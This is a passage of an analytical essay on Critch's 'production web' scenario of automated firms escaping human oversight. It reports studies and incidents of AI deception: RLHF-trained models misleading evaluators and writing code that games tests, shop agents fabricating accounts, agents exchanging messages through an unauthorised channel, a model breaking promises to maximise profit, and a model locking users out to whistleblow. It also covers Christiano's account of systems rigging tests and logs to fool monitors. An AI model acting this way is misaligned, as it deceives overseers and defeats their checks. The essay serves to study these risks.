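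Reporters are fairly good at exposing fabrications. The unknown polling firm behind the false Wisconsin poll also published one that put Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, nearly 12 points ahead. Axios reports that Bass cited it as evidence of her momentum, then deleted her post once the poll turned out to be bogus. A fake poll is easy to expose because a firm that conducted a real one can show its data. Selective disclosure is harder to expose because reporters have to find facts that nobody has published, and in version 1a the companies' transactions leave almost no paper trail.

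Leaks have often supplied such facts, but they usually come from employees, and a company in the production web has hardly any. Suppliers, neighbours and recently retired staff would know something for a while. The effect of a leak also depends on what it reveals. Suppose someone leaks one of the six bad effects, and readers treat it as a fifth random report. The odds that the firms are beneficial are multiplied by 0.5, falling from 9.38 to 1 to 4.69 to 1, so the probability drops only from 90% to 82%. If the leak instead shows that the site checked ten effects and left out the six bad ones, the probability drops to 13%.

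Naming the owner of an anonymous site could have a similar effect, because readers would then have a reason to ask what the owner knows but has not published. The people most likely to know the name may work at outside firms that host the site, register its address or sell its advertising space.

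## Reports to boards, auditors and regulators

Unlike newspaper readers, boards, auditors and regulators can order a company to answer questions and hand over its records. They can still lose track of an automated company if it keeps no records that a person can read, produces more records than anyone can check, or shapes its reports to satisfy the people who read them.

### One decision on its way to the overseers

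Suppose an automated concrete company stops recycling its water and starts pumping fresh water from under a nearby town because this saves $4 million a year. The pumping will empty the town's wells within twenty years. The company's software chose this plan by scoring millions of possible plans, and it saved only the winning score and the new pump settings. A director who asks why water use has risen gets a file of numbers with no explanation, because nobody designed the software to record one. Auditors face a similar problem in version 1a of the scenario once the companies adopt digital currencies.

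Suppose the law requires a plain-English explanation of every decision, and the company complies honestly. Its software makes 40,000 decisions a day. Ten inspectors who spend five minutes on each explanation can read 960 in an eight-hour day, or 2.4% of them. If 1% of decisions broke a rule, a random sample of 960 would contain about ten violations, so the inspectors would almost certainly find some. But they have only a 2.4% chance of picking the one explanation that mentions the town's water. Auditors usually improve their odds by checking the most expensive decisions first. That would catch a single $4 million change, but not one that the software made through hundreds of small adjustments to the pumps.

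The directors can't read 40,000 explanations a day either, so they ask for a two-page summary every quarter. The software tries different kinds of summary and keeps the kind that the board approves with the fewest questions. The next summary reports, truthfully, that water costs have fallen by 60%. The regulator limits how much the company may take from each well. The company has drilled more wells, so every figure the regulator receives is within the limit.

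Only the summary and the figures for the regulator involve an attempt to satisfy an overseer. An honest company that does not care what its overseers believe could still leave them with unreadable records, or far too many, just by making decisions quickly. Punishing companies for lying would not help with either problem. The detailed reports that governments demand in version 1c could help a director who has nothing to read, but they would give inspectors even more to read.

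### Filings written for machine readers

Companies run by people already publish more than investors can read. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, cite research showing that the annual reports of American public companies became about five times as long between 2005 and 2017. Investors responded by having software read the reports, and Cao and colleagues studied whether companies then changed what they wrote.

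Cao and colleagues collected 359,819 annual and quarterly reports that 13,763 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2003 and 2016. The Commission's logs show which internet addresses downloaded each report. They counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in one day. Machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of the total. Several of the heaviest users were hedge funds that trade by algorithm.

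The test relied on a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011. The list became a standard tool for software that rates the tone of company reports. An older list from Harvard had been available for years, but almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. If companies were writing for machines, those with the most machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list after 2011, with no similar change for the Harvard list.

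Until 2011, use of the newly listed words had followed similar trends at companies with many machine readers and companies with few. Afterwards, a company with one standard deviation more machine downloads (a standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ) cut its use of these words by a further 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points. The average report contained 1.63 such words per 100, so this amounts to roughly ten fewer out of about 163 in a 10,000-word report. Use of the Harvard words did not fall. The words that companies avoided most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined". The result held after Cao and colleagues allowed for actual restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives.

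The effect is small, and the people who wrote the reports had to worry about lawsuits. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits changed their wording less, while those that needed outside money changed it more. But companies adapted within a few years of learning how the checker worked, without necessarily stating anything false. The word counts also became worse at predicting share returns after 2011, though companies' rewording may not be the reason. Cao and colleagues point out that this often happens once researchers publish a way to predict returns. A regulator that screens reports with software whose rules are public should still expect companies to word their reports to suit it. A company whose own software drafts the reports could test thousands of versions against those rules overnight.

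Machine readers may have the opposite effect on figures. Cao, Liang and Moon argue in *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* that financial statements are easier to verify than tone, so machine readers could leave managers less room to adjust the statements. The concrete company could choose any tone to describe its water use, but it would find it harder to adjust a figure that someone else had also measured.

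### Models that learned to convince their evaluators

An AI system can also learn to satisfy a checker without anyone intending it to. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training made two small models more accurate or only more convincing.

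One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The evaluators earned more when they were right.

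Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the training signal, but barely improved correctness. In the most striking case, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators usually ran only two or three simple tests on a program, so they imitated this in training by rewarding the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators devised, and its code became harder to read. A system trained only to win approval can therefore produce unreadable records as a side effect.

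Researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code, and a detector could identify almost perfectly when it was doing so. Wen and colleagues also tried this detector on their own models, where it performed no better than chance.

The models had about seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators worked under severe time limits, so the percentages describe past results and are not estimates for current systems. Later experiments by El and Zou and by Hackenburg and colleagues studied the question with simulated audiences and members of the public, but neither tested trained auditors with access to a company's records.

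### What AI managers told their owners

AI agents have managed a few small businesses as tests. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by an AI agent called Claudius in partnership with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI systems. Anthropic found that in the first phase, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also reported a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist, and its replies sounded annoyed when a real employee pointed this out. It then claimed to be a person in a blue blazer. Its notes later explained that claim by describing a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke. An auditor who had only those notes would have found a clear but false explanation.

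In the second phase, Anthropic put another agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, which would have looked excellent in a report to a board. But Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money despite Cash's management. After one night of chatting, Cash wrote a progress report claiming an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Both agents also approved a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Cash was a poor check on Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

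Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to run the shop, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. Five months after the April opening, a visitor found the shop without customers and still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

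Luna also gave false accounts of its own work. According to Claw Times, which relays reporting by NBC News, Luna told NBC that it had ordered tea for the shop. The shop does not sell tea, and Luna emailed a correction minutes later. Luna also said it had signed the lease, but the law required a person to sign it before a notary. Anyone could check this claim against a document that Luna had not written.

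A true report could have been just as unhelpful. In August 2026 Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written the attendance policy, forgotten it, and needed to be told to look it up. A one-line report to the owners that an employee had broken the attendance policy would have been accurate, but only the conversation logs showed what had gone wrong.

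The staff at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm exposed the AI manager's errors themselves. The manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and the baristas eventually displayed its strange purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

Most of these mistakes look like the result of agents making things up or being too eager to please, and there is little sign that they were trying to hide anything from their owners. The published examples are also not a representative sample. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except marketing for Andon Labs, and funny mistakes attract more attention than competent stock-taking. Employees, customers and reporters caught many of the errors, and the founders say they monitor every interaction, but a company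 in the production web would have almost no employees to notice errors, and its owners could not read every log.

### Records that people can read

Critch and Russell offer food and drug regulation as a precedent. Nobody can detect a trace of lead in one meal, but small amounts add up to serious harm over years. American regulators manage such dangers partly by testing products and partly by requiring grocery stores and pharmacies to keep legible records. The concrete company's pumping poses a similar danger, since each day's use looks harmless.

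A rule like this depends on the company recording its reasons when it makes a decision, in words a person can follow. To avoid overwhelming inspectors, regulators could require full explanations only for certain subjects, such as land, water and large purchases. Project Vend gives this idea some support, because one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A procedure like that creates a short record at a point where someone can easily check it.

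A language model can write a sensible explanation for a decision that another program made for different reasons. Inspectors can check from the explanation alone whether it is clear and consistent, but to check whether it is true, they need evidence the company did not produce, such as an electricity bill for its pumps. In the production web, the electricity supplier would be another automated company, perhaps with equally unreadable records.

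### Independent auditors

Besides opening its books, a company has to let auditors visit its sites, question its suppliers and run its decision software on their own test cases. For example, they could double the price of fresh water in a test of the concrete company's software and see whether it started recycling again. The tests have to be unpredictable, because Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass the simple tests that its evaluators were likely to run.

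Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason not to challenge them too hard. Relying on the company's documents can be a bigger problem. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee when it could have asked the bank directly. EY missed the problem even though Wirecard's documents were readable and there were not too many of them.

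Auditors of automated companies would also need independent software. If the auditor's AI system runs on the same model as the company's, it may approve the same mistakes, as Seymour Cash did with the onions.

### Automated checking

Only software can read 40,000 explanations a day. Suppose a checking program flags 90% of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would produce about 400 false alarms a day, which the ten inspectors could review in less than half their time. Their chance of finding the decision about the town's water would rise from 2.4% to 90%.

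The 90% figure is based on the assumption that the company's records are accurate and that its software has not learned to get past the checker. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, expects AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, even if everything goes well. He also describes how a system rewarded for good measurements could cheat, starting with flattery and moving on to rigged tests, false logs and control of the server that holds the logs. When people catch a system cheating and penalise it, training could teach it either to stop or to cheat only where nobody will notice. Christiano does not know which is more likely.

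The checker and the company's software could also cooperate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. Regulators would therefore have to control the checker's training and its connections to other systems, and the company would have to supply complete, machine-readable data.

Even a loyal checker is useless if its only evidence comes from the company, because it would just find that the company's water report agrees with the company's own meter readings. A gauge owned by the regulator in one of the town's wells would show the water level falling even if nobody understood why the company was pumping. But the regulator would have to think of monitoring the water, and then notice the fall while the town could still do without the company's concrete.

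## Whether aligned AI systems would warn people

A regulator who never thought to measure the water in a town's wells could still learn about the danger from the company's own AI system, if the system volunteered the information. In 2021, readers of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* debated in the comments whether AI systems would do this. Some argued that systems aligned with their owners would warn them well before people lost control, and that Critch's stories could therefore happen only if the systems failed to serve their owners.

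### The boardroom objection

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that the management assistants and DAOs in the stories are not aligned with their individual owners. She read the disaster as an ordinary alignment failure that happens in many companies at once. Critch asked her to point to one decision in the stories that showed a system was badly misaligned with its owner.

In his reply, Christiano pointed to the board members in version 1a, who worry because they can no longer tell whether their companies serve people. He asked why an aligned chief executive would not "sit down with the board" and discuss the situation openly. Even if competition had trapped all the companies in behavior none of them wanted, he argued, an aligned system would want people's help in getting out. In the story, the shareholders run out of drinking water while the factories get all the electricity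 they need. Christiano also asked what happens to the proceeds, since an aligned company could automate, trade and produce as fast as its rivals, then pass the profits to its shareholders to spend on food and clean water.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, later extended the argument to governments. None of the three wrote it out step by step, but together they need five premises:

1. Each AI system is intent-aligned, which means that it tries to do what the person or body it serves wants.
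2. The system can see the danger coming.
3. It tells the people it serves.
4. The warning reaches people with the power to stop the companies.
5. Those people want to stop the companies, and manage it before the point of no return.

If all five premises are true, people keep control. Kosoy and Christiano concluded that premise 1 is false in the stories. Critch believed that people could still lose control even when AI systems come close to satisfying it.

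Another commenter noted that a company can raise its share price while harming its shareholders, for example by poisoning the place where they live. A system that served only the share price would have no reason to warn them about the poison. Christiano's argument therefore depends on the system looking after the shareholders' overall welfare, and companies run by humans don't always do this either.

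### The dropped check-ins

Critch replied that the conversation in the boardroom would happen at first, with the automated chief executive meeting the board regularly and the directors correcting its course. But meetings take time, and rivals that skip them work faster, so the board tells the system to act increasingly on its own. The system might warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Critch imagines the board answering, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to negotiate an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as an obstacle.

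The system in this account is honest and warns the board. The warning achieves nothing because the board can stop only its own company, which would then lose business to its competitors.

Christiano called such a system a paradigm example of misalignment because it would keep him "locally happy" while drifting further from what he really wants. If people can recover what a system takes from them only by constantly checking on it, the fault is in the system rather than in too little checking.

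A third commenter suspected that the two men had different amounts of work in mind. If a small team can carry out a check-in within a couple of days, the system was probably only slightly misaligned. If the check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, it was badly misaligned to begin with. Critch's story is harder to believe if check-ins are short. A company that stopped all work for two days every quarter would lose about 2% of its time, and it could lose less by keeping its factories running while the directors met. Rivals would have to be very closely matched for such a small loss to decide which of them survives.

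Kosoy thought that aligned AI systems could also take over the job of reaching agreements. People could ask them to design more cooperative successors, and even an uncooperative system would have a reason to change if it saw a small chance that others would too. Christiano agreed with Critch that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, but thought it could at least tell its board that a bargain was needed.

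### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch put part of the disagreement down to the word "aligned". Christiano seemed to use it as a yes-or-no property, while Critch meant a quantity that can be higher or lower. He warned against treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1. One raised to the millionth power is still 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

A system that has a 0.9999 probability of getting each decision right has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row. At 40,000 decisions a day, the concrete company's software would reach a million in 25 days and make about a hundred mistakes in that time.

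A hundred mistakes are a serious problem only if they push in the same direction, or if one of them cannot be undone. A system that is trying to help would also correct mistakes it noticed. Critch acknowledged that a system close enough to perfect alignment might improve itself in this way, but he doubted that the range of alignment levels that are "close enough" is wide. Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees. He objected that the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care, which is far from being 0.9999 aligned.

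By the end of the exchange, Critch described the production web as misaligned with people overall, although each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep operating. The danger, then, is that people accept too low a standard of alignment. Christiano also expected the standard to be low, since many customers will be reasonably happy with a system that appears to do a good job, pleases the board and passes its audits. He saw this as a reason to work on alignment now, because commercial pressure alone may not make the systems safe.

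### Whether governments would listen

Shulman's argument does not depend on the boards. In 2021 the American economy was worth more than $20 trillion and the Chinese economy more than $14 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated in a few countries than economic output was. Leading powers regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If a government's AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extermination, its leaders would learn that they would die along with everyone else. Only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could give up a lot of growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman allowed for an exception if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

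Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that, within this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. He gave no calculation for either number, so both are little more than his opinion in 2021.

*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* objects that clear warnings often bring too little action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has warned of severe consequences, with broad scientific support, and governments have still done less than the problem requires. Shulman had already considered this comparison, and he expected leaders to treat a warning about AI like a threat of nuclear war. Leaders who avoid a nuclear war save their own lives, whereas cutting emissions mostly helps other people, later.

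Whether leaders would treat a warning like one about climate change or one about a nuclear threat depends on how early it comes. In version 1a, the damage is gradual and comes after people rely on the factories. A warning early enough to be useful would concern a danger many years away, while goods are cheap and getting cheaper, and leaders would probably treat it much as they have treated climate change. By the time the danger resembled a nuclear threat, people might already be unwilling to accept what they would lose by stopping the factories.

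Premise 2 also fails if honest advisers are wrong. In a variant of Critch's war story, another commenter imagined military AI systems that sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation and assure their governments that no catastrophe will follow. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irrevocably hand control to systems so poor at forecasting. The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems do well at other tasks and assume they were good at forecasting too.

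### The efficiency subculture

Critch also described how people could lose control without any event that would bring leaders together. Two societies, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture arises that puts efficient business above those values, and its AI systems are aligned with its members. The subculture comes to dominate public discourse in A, and its fully automated companies make A more productive than B. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders have too little power to restrain the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow to keep up. Each step is too small to make regulators respond. Eventually the members of the subcultures also lose control, through carelessness or by choice.

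Critch does not explain how the subculture comes to dominate the public discussion. It could use misleading publicity, or simply point to the rising output. He later added that the subculture would have a reason to trick everyone else into thinking it would not take over.

Christiano asked why the subculture would win. He thought the cost of caring about people was tiny compared with the wealth that automation would create. He estimated that if the average person saves and invests 99% of their income and you save only 95%, your share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

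A simple model gives an even smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate *s*, then growth by a factor of 10,000 multiplies a person's share by

10,000^(*s*/0.99 − 1).

For *s* = 0.95 this is about 0.69, so you would lose less than a third of your share while becoming nearly 6,900 times richer.

The result is much worse for someone who saves 25%, roughly the global rate that Christiano gives for 2021. Their wealth still grows tenfold, but their share shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size. They can afford more furniture and electronics, but may be unable to afford farmland, because its supply is nearly fixed and the other bidders' wealth has grown 10,000-fold. Christiano's argument holds for people who invest nearly everything and live on a small part of a huge income, and he thinks a small part would be enough to keep everyone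 safe and comfortable. He adds that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers. If countries cut taxes to attract companies, as they loosen rules in version 1c, this protection weakens, though he expected the change to be slow.

Critch's other explanation was that companies that all value production would cooperate easily, and that everyone else would invest in them or copy them. Christiano replied that an American manufacturer gains nothing by giving its methods to a Chinese rival, so companies that shared their methods freely would lose to companies that charged for them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. Companies run by people can make the same deal, only more slowly, so this does not explain why automated companies would gain an advantage by ignoring human values. The two did not reach agreement.

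### Fixing faults one at a time

People might not need an AI system to warn them if its mistakes were visible and easy to correct. *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* (SammyDMartin and Clarke, 2021) compares seven stories in which AI takes over, including the fast and slow versions of the production web. It compares them partly by how "hackable" alignment is, meaning how far people can keep systems aligned by spotting faults and improving the oversight, sensors or rewards.

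If alignment is very hackable, these repairs are enough and nobody loses control. If it is barely hackable, systems misbehave early and badly, and governments may respond to the accidents by halting development. The cases in between are dangerous because repairs work for years and then fail once the systems are far more powerful. Martin and Clarke place the slow production web in this middle range, along with Christiano's companion story. In the fast version, repairs might well have worked, but events move too quickly for anyone to make them.

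SammyDMartin and Clarke also expect harm to show up sooner in the slow web than in Christiano's story, because the web's companies are not trying to make things look good. To explain why people would see the accidents and carry on, they point to very strong competition, benefits to stakeholders and regulatory capture. The first two are in Critch's text, but regulatory capture is a stretch, since no company in the slow versions lobbies a regulator.

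### Lying, misleading outsiders and not being asked

Whether an aligned system would warn people depends on whom the system deceives, if anyone. The concrete company emptying a town's wells could keep the town uninformed in three ways.

The company's AI system could tell the directors that the wells are refilling when it knows they are not. Kosoy and Christiano would say this breaks premise 1, because the directors want to know the truth. This failure might still not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Shulman pointed out that alignment would have to fail in governments as well as companies, since a minister with an honest adviser could learn what the directors had not. But if the company and the ministry bought their systems from the same developer, both systems could have the same fault.

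The system could instead tell the directors everything and then, on their instructions, write publicity that reassures the town. It is intent-aligned, has seen the danger and has told the people it serves, so premises 1 to 3 hold. Premise 4 fails because no one outside the boardroom is warned. Christiano's question about the chief executive does not apply here, because the meeting took place and the directors decided to keep quiet.

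Company directors would be unlikely to hide damage that they expected to kill them. They might hide damage to a town where none of them lives, or a risk to which their own company adds very little. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, imagined a businessman named Bob who knowingly prefers a future in which his business thrives to a longer and better one for humanity. Even if most directors were less extreme than Bob, enough boards hiding local damage could delay regulation until the combined damage was hard to stop. By then the directors would want help from the public they had reassured. A government's honest AI adviser could expose the damage only if it had evidence from outside the companies, such as readings from the regulator's own gauge in a well.

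Finally, the directors could ask about water costs, learn that these have fallen by 60%, and never ask how long the wells will last. The system answers every question honestly, but nobody receives the warning, so premise 3 fails. Christiano would probably say that premise 1 fails too, since an aligned system would realise that the directors wanted to know about the wells. But a short summary for the board has to leave out almost everything, and it may not mention the wells.

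This failure is the easiest to remedy. A board could ask its AI system every quarter what the company is doing that the directors would object to if they understood it. That would take minutes, so competitive pressure could not easily force boards to drop it. Shulman has since discussed how the COVID-19 pandemic might have gone if leaders had had AI advisers that everyone trusted. Once such advice had proved sound, failing to ask for it could seem closer to falsifying the accounts than to an honest mistake.

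### Whether models mislead outsiders for a business

Experiments have tested the second situation, in which a system serves its owner at the expense of outsiders. In work that Zhe Su, Maarten Sap and colleagues presented in 2025, language models talked to simulated people while pursuing a goal that conflicted with honesty, such as selling a car with known faults. Every model was truthful less than half the time. Models instructed to tell the truth did so more often, but still lied in some conversations. The researchers chose situations in which honesty would hurt the model's goal, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary sales conversations, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

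In February 2026, Andon Labs, the startup behind the AI-run shops, saw similar conduct from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company put the model in charge of a simulated vending machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also promised suppliers exclusivity while buying from others. Nobody had told it to lie, but the instruction encouraged ruthlessness, and there were signs that the model had recognised the business as a simulation.

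Whether a model misleads people seems to depend a great deal on the business's instructions. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the product description, and misrepresentation stayed rare in the sales pitches. Nay's model hid a drug company's motive when instructed to. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a board that wanted to mislead the public could probably get a lot of help from models like these.

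A model could also warn outsiders without its owners' permission. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4's users were committing serious wrongdoing. When the model had the necessary tools and an instruction to take initiative, it sometimes locked the users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic did not count this as a success, since a model with incomplete information could accuse innocent people. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks the model to be honest with everyone it deals with, but also to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. If a model in charge of the concrete company followed both rules, it would warn the directors and refuse to write a false statement about the wells, but it would not alert the town if the directors did nothing.

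## Whether control of communication causes the loss of control

If the directors of the concrete company keep quiet about the wells, the town finds out about the danger later. The delay changes the outcome only if the town would have stopped the pumping had it known sooner. Likewise, in the production web as a whole, automated firms might come to write or select most of what overseers hear about them, and overseers might also lose control of the firms, without one causing the other.

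### Four possible roles

Control of communication could play four different roles in a loss of control.

| Role | What would have to be true | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Overseers never lose control unless firms control communication | One loss of control without it |
| Sufficient condition | Overseers always lose control once firms control communication, whatever else happens | One case in which overseers still manage to stop such firms |
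| Contributory cause | Other things being equal, overseers lose control more often or sooner when firms control communication | No difference in how often or how soon |
| Mere sign | Something else, such as fast automation, produces both | A difference that remains between equally automated economies |

Firms' control of communication could be strongly associated with overseers' loss of control without causing it. Suppose 50 economies automate quickly and 50 slowly. Overseers lose control in 60% of the fast economies and 10% of the slow ones, regardless of who controls communication. Firms control communication in 40 of the fast economies and 10 of the slow ones. Overseers then lose control in 25 of the 50 economies where firms control communication (24 fast and 1 slow), but in only 10 of the other 50 (6 fast and 4 slow).

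Among the fast economies, overseers lose control in 24 of the 40 where firms control communication and in 6 of the 10 where they don't, which is 60% in both groups. A free press would not have saved any of these economies, although comparing the overall rates of 50% and 20% would lead people to blame the media.

### Testing the roles on the stories

Version 1a ends in extinction without any automated news sites or lobbyists. If its plot is possible, control of communication is not necessary for that outcome. Critch gives people reasons to miss the danger even if no company is hiding it, including cheap goods and the missing paper trail. In the 2023 retelling, Critch and Russell describe a turning point that is "difficult for the characters in it to perceive", and nobody in the story is concealing it.

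*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes another route, in which AI becomes more capable, companies use it widely, and people lose their jobs until they cannot afford to meet their basic needs. This route doesn't depend on communication, because people would lose their jobs even if they were told the truth at every stage.

Control of communication is not sufficient to cause the loss of control even in Version 1d, the strongest case, where the DAOs select news that reaches almost everyone. People still eventually realise "with collective certainty" that the DAOs' objectives conflict with human survival, and favourable news at most delays this discovery. They cannot act on it because the factories are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. If the DAOs had run only news sites, people could have switched them off once they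 understood.

People would still have control under the definition used here even if, as a defender of the sufficient condition could argue, good enough publicity kept them from ever wanting to switch anything off. They could stop the firms if they chose to. That may be little comfort if they never choose to, but publicity doesn't have this lasting effect in any version of the story. In all four versions from 2021, people eventually understand what is happening but cannot act. In the 2023 version, they may still manage a shutdown, but it would cause decades of hardship.

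Version 1c is the strongest case against giving communication a large role in the loss of control. Some citizens see the problem and ask officials to shut the web down, but they fail because a shutdown would mean civil war. However, only some people object in this version, and the war would be against both the companies and "the people depending on" them. If those people also wanted a shutdown, the government would have to fight only the companies. They would first have to believe that they could survive a shutdown, and that belief depends partly on what they have heard.

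The main support for control of communication as a contributory cause comes from version 1d, where governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs appear beneficial. This is partly because of the news the DAOs select and partly because they are giving away houses and food. People who are given a house would think well of the DAOs without favorable news coverage, so the gifts may account for most of the delay.

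The favourable articles cannot explain why nobody prevented the DAOs from starting to build their defended facilities. Construction begins within the first six months, and the articles reach almost everyone only in months 6 to 12. The earlier leaks might be part of the explanation, because from about day 90 they make companies more willing to deal with DAOs.

Comparing versions is a weak test of the media's effect. Versions 1a and 1d differ in their media, but also in their speed, the kind of organisation involved and the gifts to homeowners. A fair test would remove only the news sites from version 1d, but Critch did not write that version.

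The versions are also not independent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch made 1b and 1c by editing 1a, marking his additions and deletions, and kept its ending almost word for word. The similar endings show that he could imagine different ways to reach the same result, but they are not evidence that the real world would be equally hard to divert.

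### When another step can take its place

Critch's robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. If that also applies to communication, removing one channel may not change the result, even though that channel brought it about in a particular version of the scenario.

Suppose the town council is about to vote on limiting the concrete company's pumping. The company's software sends residents reassuring messages, the residents lose interest, and the council drops the limit. Without the messages, the company would have threatened to close its plant, and the council would have dropped the limit anyway. The messages caused the limit's defeat, but banning them would not have saved the wells. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before a backup cause can.

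A history of this town should therefore name the messages as a cause, but a law meant to protect the next town also has to address the threat to leave. This fits Critch's claim that changing the structure can be easier than correcting one company at a time.

Removing one method of influence can still help, even if a company can substitute others. Suppose a company has four ways to block a law: supplying officials with analysis, faking public support, giving gifts and threatening to leave. Each has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. The law passes only if all four fail, which happens 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of the time. Eliminating fake support doubles that to 0.5³ = 12.5%, though the company still wins seven times out of eight. The gain would be smaller if the company moved its budget for fake support to the other three methods.

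Critch also allows for differences in timing, since he writes that governments and banks need only fall behind "eventually" for the web to escape. If people delay the process by ten years, it may still finish, but they have ten more years to agree on a way to end it.

### A simple timing model

The effect of a delay depends on how much time people have. In a very simple model, they lose control if

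time to notice + time to agree > time to the point of no return.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. People ordinarily take 8 months to notice the danger and 10 to agree on a response, or 18 in total. When firms control communication, these rise to 14 and 16 months, or 30 in total.

| Time to the point of no return | Ordinary communication (18 months) | Firms control communication (30 months) |
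|---|---|---|
| 12 months | People lose control | People lose control |
| 24 months | People keep control | People lose control |
| 48 months | People keep control | People keep control |

The firms' control of communication changes the outcome only in the middle case. With a 12-month deadline, people would have been too late even with ordinary news, so control of communication accompanies the loss of control without causing it. With a 48-month deadline, the firms' publicity delays people by a year, but they still act in time. In general, control of communication changes the outcome whenever the deadline is at least 18 months but less than 30.

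Nobody would know the deadline in advance. If it were equally likely to fall at any time in the next 60 months, people would lose control 18/60 = 30% of the time with ordinary communication and 30/60 = 50% of the time when firms control it. In this model, control of communication contributes to the loss of control overall, although it makes no difference in most individual cases.

Firms could also bring the deadline forward by persuading people to depend on them sooner. Suppose their publicity delays people by only 3 months, from month 18 to month 21, but also convinces so many of them to give up their own farms that the deadline moves from month 24 to month 20. People then lose control, although neither change alone would have been enough.

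Overseers can shorten the left-hand side too. A town could decide in advance that pumping stops automatically if the water in its wells drops by two metres. This would cut the time to agree almost to zero, leaving 8 months in ordinary conditions and 14 when firms control communication. The town would then meet a 24-month deadline whether or not firms controlled communication, but would miss a 12-month deadline only if they did.

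The model leaves out the time needed to carry out a shutdown, which could be long if people first have to rebuild their own farms and power stations. It also assumes that people eventually agree, but in version 1c they may never do so, because each country gains by having looser rules than its neighbours. Better news coverage would make a difference there only if it also changed what countries were willing to promise each other.

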